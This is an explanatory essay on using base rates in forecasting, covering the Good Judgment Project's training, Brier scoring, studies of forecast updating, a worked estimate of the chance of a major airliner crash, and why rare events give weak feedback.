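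In their sample explanation, one or two of more than 50,000 young athletes may have a cardiac arrest in a year, while dozens of teenagers die driving to practice. The comparison is misleading because the two counts must describe groups of very different sizes. If the teenagers came from the same 50,000, at least 48 per 100,000 would die that way each year, about four times the death rate from all road crashes in the United States. At the national rate, about six of every 50,000 Americans die on the roads each year, so a fair comparison is still reassuring, but much less dramatic.

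The base rate of sudden cardiac death in young athletes is uncertain. Fiedorek and colleagues cite studies with estimates from 0.24 to 6.8 deaths per 100,000 athletes a year, a 28-fold range. They present no data on whether their advice works. To test it, clinics could randomly assign families to receive either their advice or the usual advice. Some months later, researchers could ask the parents how common such deaths are, how worried they feel and whether their child still plays.

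### Starting from a rate

Forecasters have had a more thorough test. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran a tournament in which teams estimated the probability of world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, trained some of its volunteers to proceed roughly like this:

1. Choose a reference group of similar past cases.
2. Use the rate in that group as the first estimate.
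3. Adjust it for what is unusual about this case.
4. Revise it as news arrives.

One forecasting question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012. A trained forecaster might first ask how often Italian prime ministers have left office in any given period of a few months, and only then consider the news from autumn 2011.

The tournament graded forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 90 percent chance and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)², or 0.02. If it doesn't happen, the score is 1.62. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.5.

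Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned people to training or no training. The module took about 45 minutes and also taught people to average several estimates and to avoid overconfidence. These are average scores from the second year, by when people made the forecast:

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
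|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The project put the superforecasters, the top 2 percent from the first year, together in teams. Their lead over everyone else was much larger than the effect of training. Among ordinary teams in the second year, trained people did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week but better in the middle weeks.

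Training that took an hour or less improved individual forecasters' scores by 10, 12, 6 and 7 percent in the tournament's four successive years. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which principles they had used, and their forecasts were more accurate when they marked comparison with similar cases. But forecasters chose which principles to mark, so better forecasters may simply have used that one more.

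This training taught people what to do, whereas the 1978 warnings mostly described what was wrong with participants' answers. The volunteers could also look up rates, unlike Lichtenstein and colleagues' participants. But they were an unusual group, since everyone needed a university degree to enter, 83 percent were men, and they enjoyed forecasting enough to continue for months.

### Small steps

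In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) examined how 515 of the project's forecasters updated their forecasts on 481 questions. They measured each person's updating habits on half of the questions and accuracy on the other half. People who made small, frequent updates scored about half a standard deviation better than average, while those who made large, infrequent ones scored about half a standard deviation worse. The typical forecaster changed a forecast by 20 percentage points at a time, compared with 11 for superforecasters.

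This doesn't mean everyone should make smaller updates. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every update up to 30 percent smaller, their final accuracy fell by up to 4 percent. Making updates 20 to 30 percent larger improved accuracy by 0.3 percent. Forecasters who made small updates did well mainly because their first estimates were good and needed less correction. Those who updated often began no more accurate than others but finished more accurate.

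Training made forecasters' updates 12 percent smaller on average, and Atanasov and colleagues estimate that these smaller updates account for about 29 percent of training's effect on accuracy. They suggest that forecasters who start from a stable base rate give less weight to each piece of news. But the tournament's questions mostly concerned events that develop gradually, whereas one result in a drug trial can justify a very large change in a forecast.

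### An airliner forecast just after a crash

*Nine killed in Florida private jet crash* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that a private jet crashed near homes in Florida on November 1, 2026, killing all nine people on board. Someone who was asked that evening to estimate the chance of a major airliner crash in the next twelve months should have ignored this crash, because private jets aren't in the reference group.

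The forecaster first needs a rate. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, gives an average of six fatal accidents a year worldwide from 2021 to 2025. If accidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, they follow a Poisson distribution, and

chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−expected number)

With six expected, the chance is 99.8 percent. A fatal accident somewhere is almost certain, so the word "major" needs a definition.

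Let it mean a crash that kills more than 50 people on board. There were seven from 2021 to 2025, in Indonesia, China, Nepal, Brazil, South Korea, Washington and the Indian city of Ahmedabad. IATA's figures imply about 172.5 million flights over those years. There were 38.7 million in 2025, so at that volume the expected number for the next year is

7 ÷ 172.5 × 38.7 = 1.57

This gives a 79 percent chance of at least one major crash. Here is how the next events would change the forecast for the twelve months that follow:

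| Evidence | Expected crashes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Record from 2021 to 2025 | 1.57 | 79% |
| One more major crash straight away | 1.79 | 83% |
| A year without a major crash | 1.28 | 72% |

The new crash moves the forecast by only four percentage points. A year without a crash moves it further, because it is more surprising than a year with one. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the rate. With only seven crashes, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 3 a year, which puts the chance of a crash between 52 and 95 percent.

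The forecast should move more if the crash reveals a fault that other aircraft share. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after flight-control software pushed its nose down, and less than five months later another crashed in Ethiopia after the same software did so again. Suppose a model makes 2 percent of the world's flights, and investigators see a 10 percent chance of a fault that would cause two extra major crashes a year. The chance of a major crash involving that model in a given year rises from about 3.5 to 12 percent. The chance of one involving any airliner rises only from 83 to 85 percent, because a crash somewhere was already likely.

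If the deadline is fixed, the forecaster also has to keep lowering the estimate as time passes without a crash. After six quiet months, the chance of a major crash in the remaining six is about 51 percent, mostly because half of the time has gone. Forecasters may often forget this. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) analysed 202 forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Events they gave a 25 percent chance happened 23.2 percent of the time when the date was fixed, but only 17.1 percent of the time when the event could happen at any point before a deadline. Tournament incentives may also explain the difference, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

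### Why rare events give weak feedback

Forecasters can learn from their scores only if mistakes affect them. Suppose that an event has a 0.1 percent chance of happening and someone forecasts 1 percent, ten times too high. Using the simpler version of the Brier score, the squared error for a single outcome, the expected cost of this mistake is

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081

Forecasting 50 percent for an event with a 40 percent chance carries a penalty of 0.01, over 120 times the penalty for the tenfold error, though the tenfold error could matter far more to someone planning for disasters.

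Waiting for results takes a very long time. Each time the event doesn't happen, the evidence favours the 0.1 percent forecast by a factor of only 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.009. If it does happen, the evidence favours the 1 percent forecast by a factor of ten. When 0.1 percent is correct, the average evidence per question, measured in natural logarithms, is

0.999 × ln(0.999 ÷ 0.99) + 0.001 × ln(0.001 ÷ 0.01) = 0.00674

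Odds of twenty to one correspond to log odds of ln 20, or about 3.0, and the expected evidence reaches that level after about 445 independent questions. At one question a year, that would take more than four centuries.

Scoring rare and common events together can hide a forecaster's skill at predicting the rare ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5 percent of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others gets an average squared error of 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good on the others gets about 0.1, which looks better because a lower error is better.

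Good results on ordinary questions don't show that someone can forecast rare events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) notes that forecasting tournaments have not yet been able to assess accuracy on unlikely long-run risks. It tests language models on simulated worlds instead, and picks the rare-event questions by the events' probability before drawing an outcome, because scoring only the disasters that occurred would reward whoever predicted disaster most often. In these simulations, the models set the upper end of their forecasts too low over longer periods.

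Aviation has another source of feedback, because safety agencies also count accidents that kill nobody. IATA recorded 51 accidents in 2025, of which eight were fatal. Trends in all accidents show up sooner than trends in fatal ones, but they can mislead if minor accidents and disasters have different causes.

### Choosing the wrong rate

Reasonable forecasters can choose different reference groups and reach different answers. IATA's count of fatal accidents rose from seven in 2024 to eight in 2025. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, counts only scheduled flights by planes above a certain weight, and its count fell from ten to four. Counts can also change with definitions. IATA (2025) reported 46 accidents for 2024, but its next edition listed 54 after a change in what it counts as an accident.

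The choice of place matters even more for the airliner forecast. U.S. airlines had one crash between 2010 and 2025 that killed more than 50 people on board, the Washington collision. That suggests a chance of about 6 percent a year instead of 79 percent. Before that collision, the record since 2010 implied a rate of zero, which was not credible.

Old base rates mislead when the risk has changed. Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* (2026) quotes IATA's director general as saying that airlines had one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights from 2012 to 2016 and one for every 5.6 million from 2021 to 2025. For the number of flights in 2025, the older rate predicts 11 fatal accidents and the newer one about seven. A short record of recent years is more current, but it contains fewer accidents, so luck affects its rate more.

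A forecaster who is unsure which of two reference groups to use can calculate a rate from each and average them, as the Good Judgment Project's training recommended for conflicting estimates. If the two rates are far apart, that is a good reason to state the forecast less confidently. Atanasov and colleagues cite the psychologist Jonathan Koehler's argument that people may be right to ignore base rates that are ambiguous, unreliable or unstable, but for many dangers the alternative is to rely on whichever cases come to mind.
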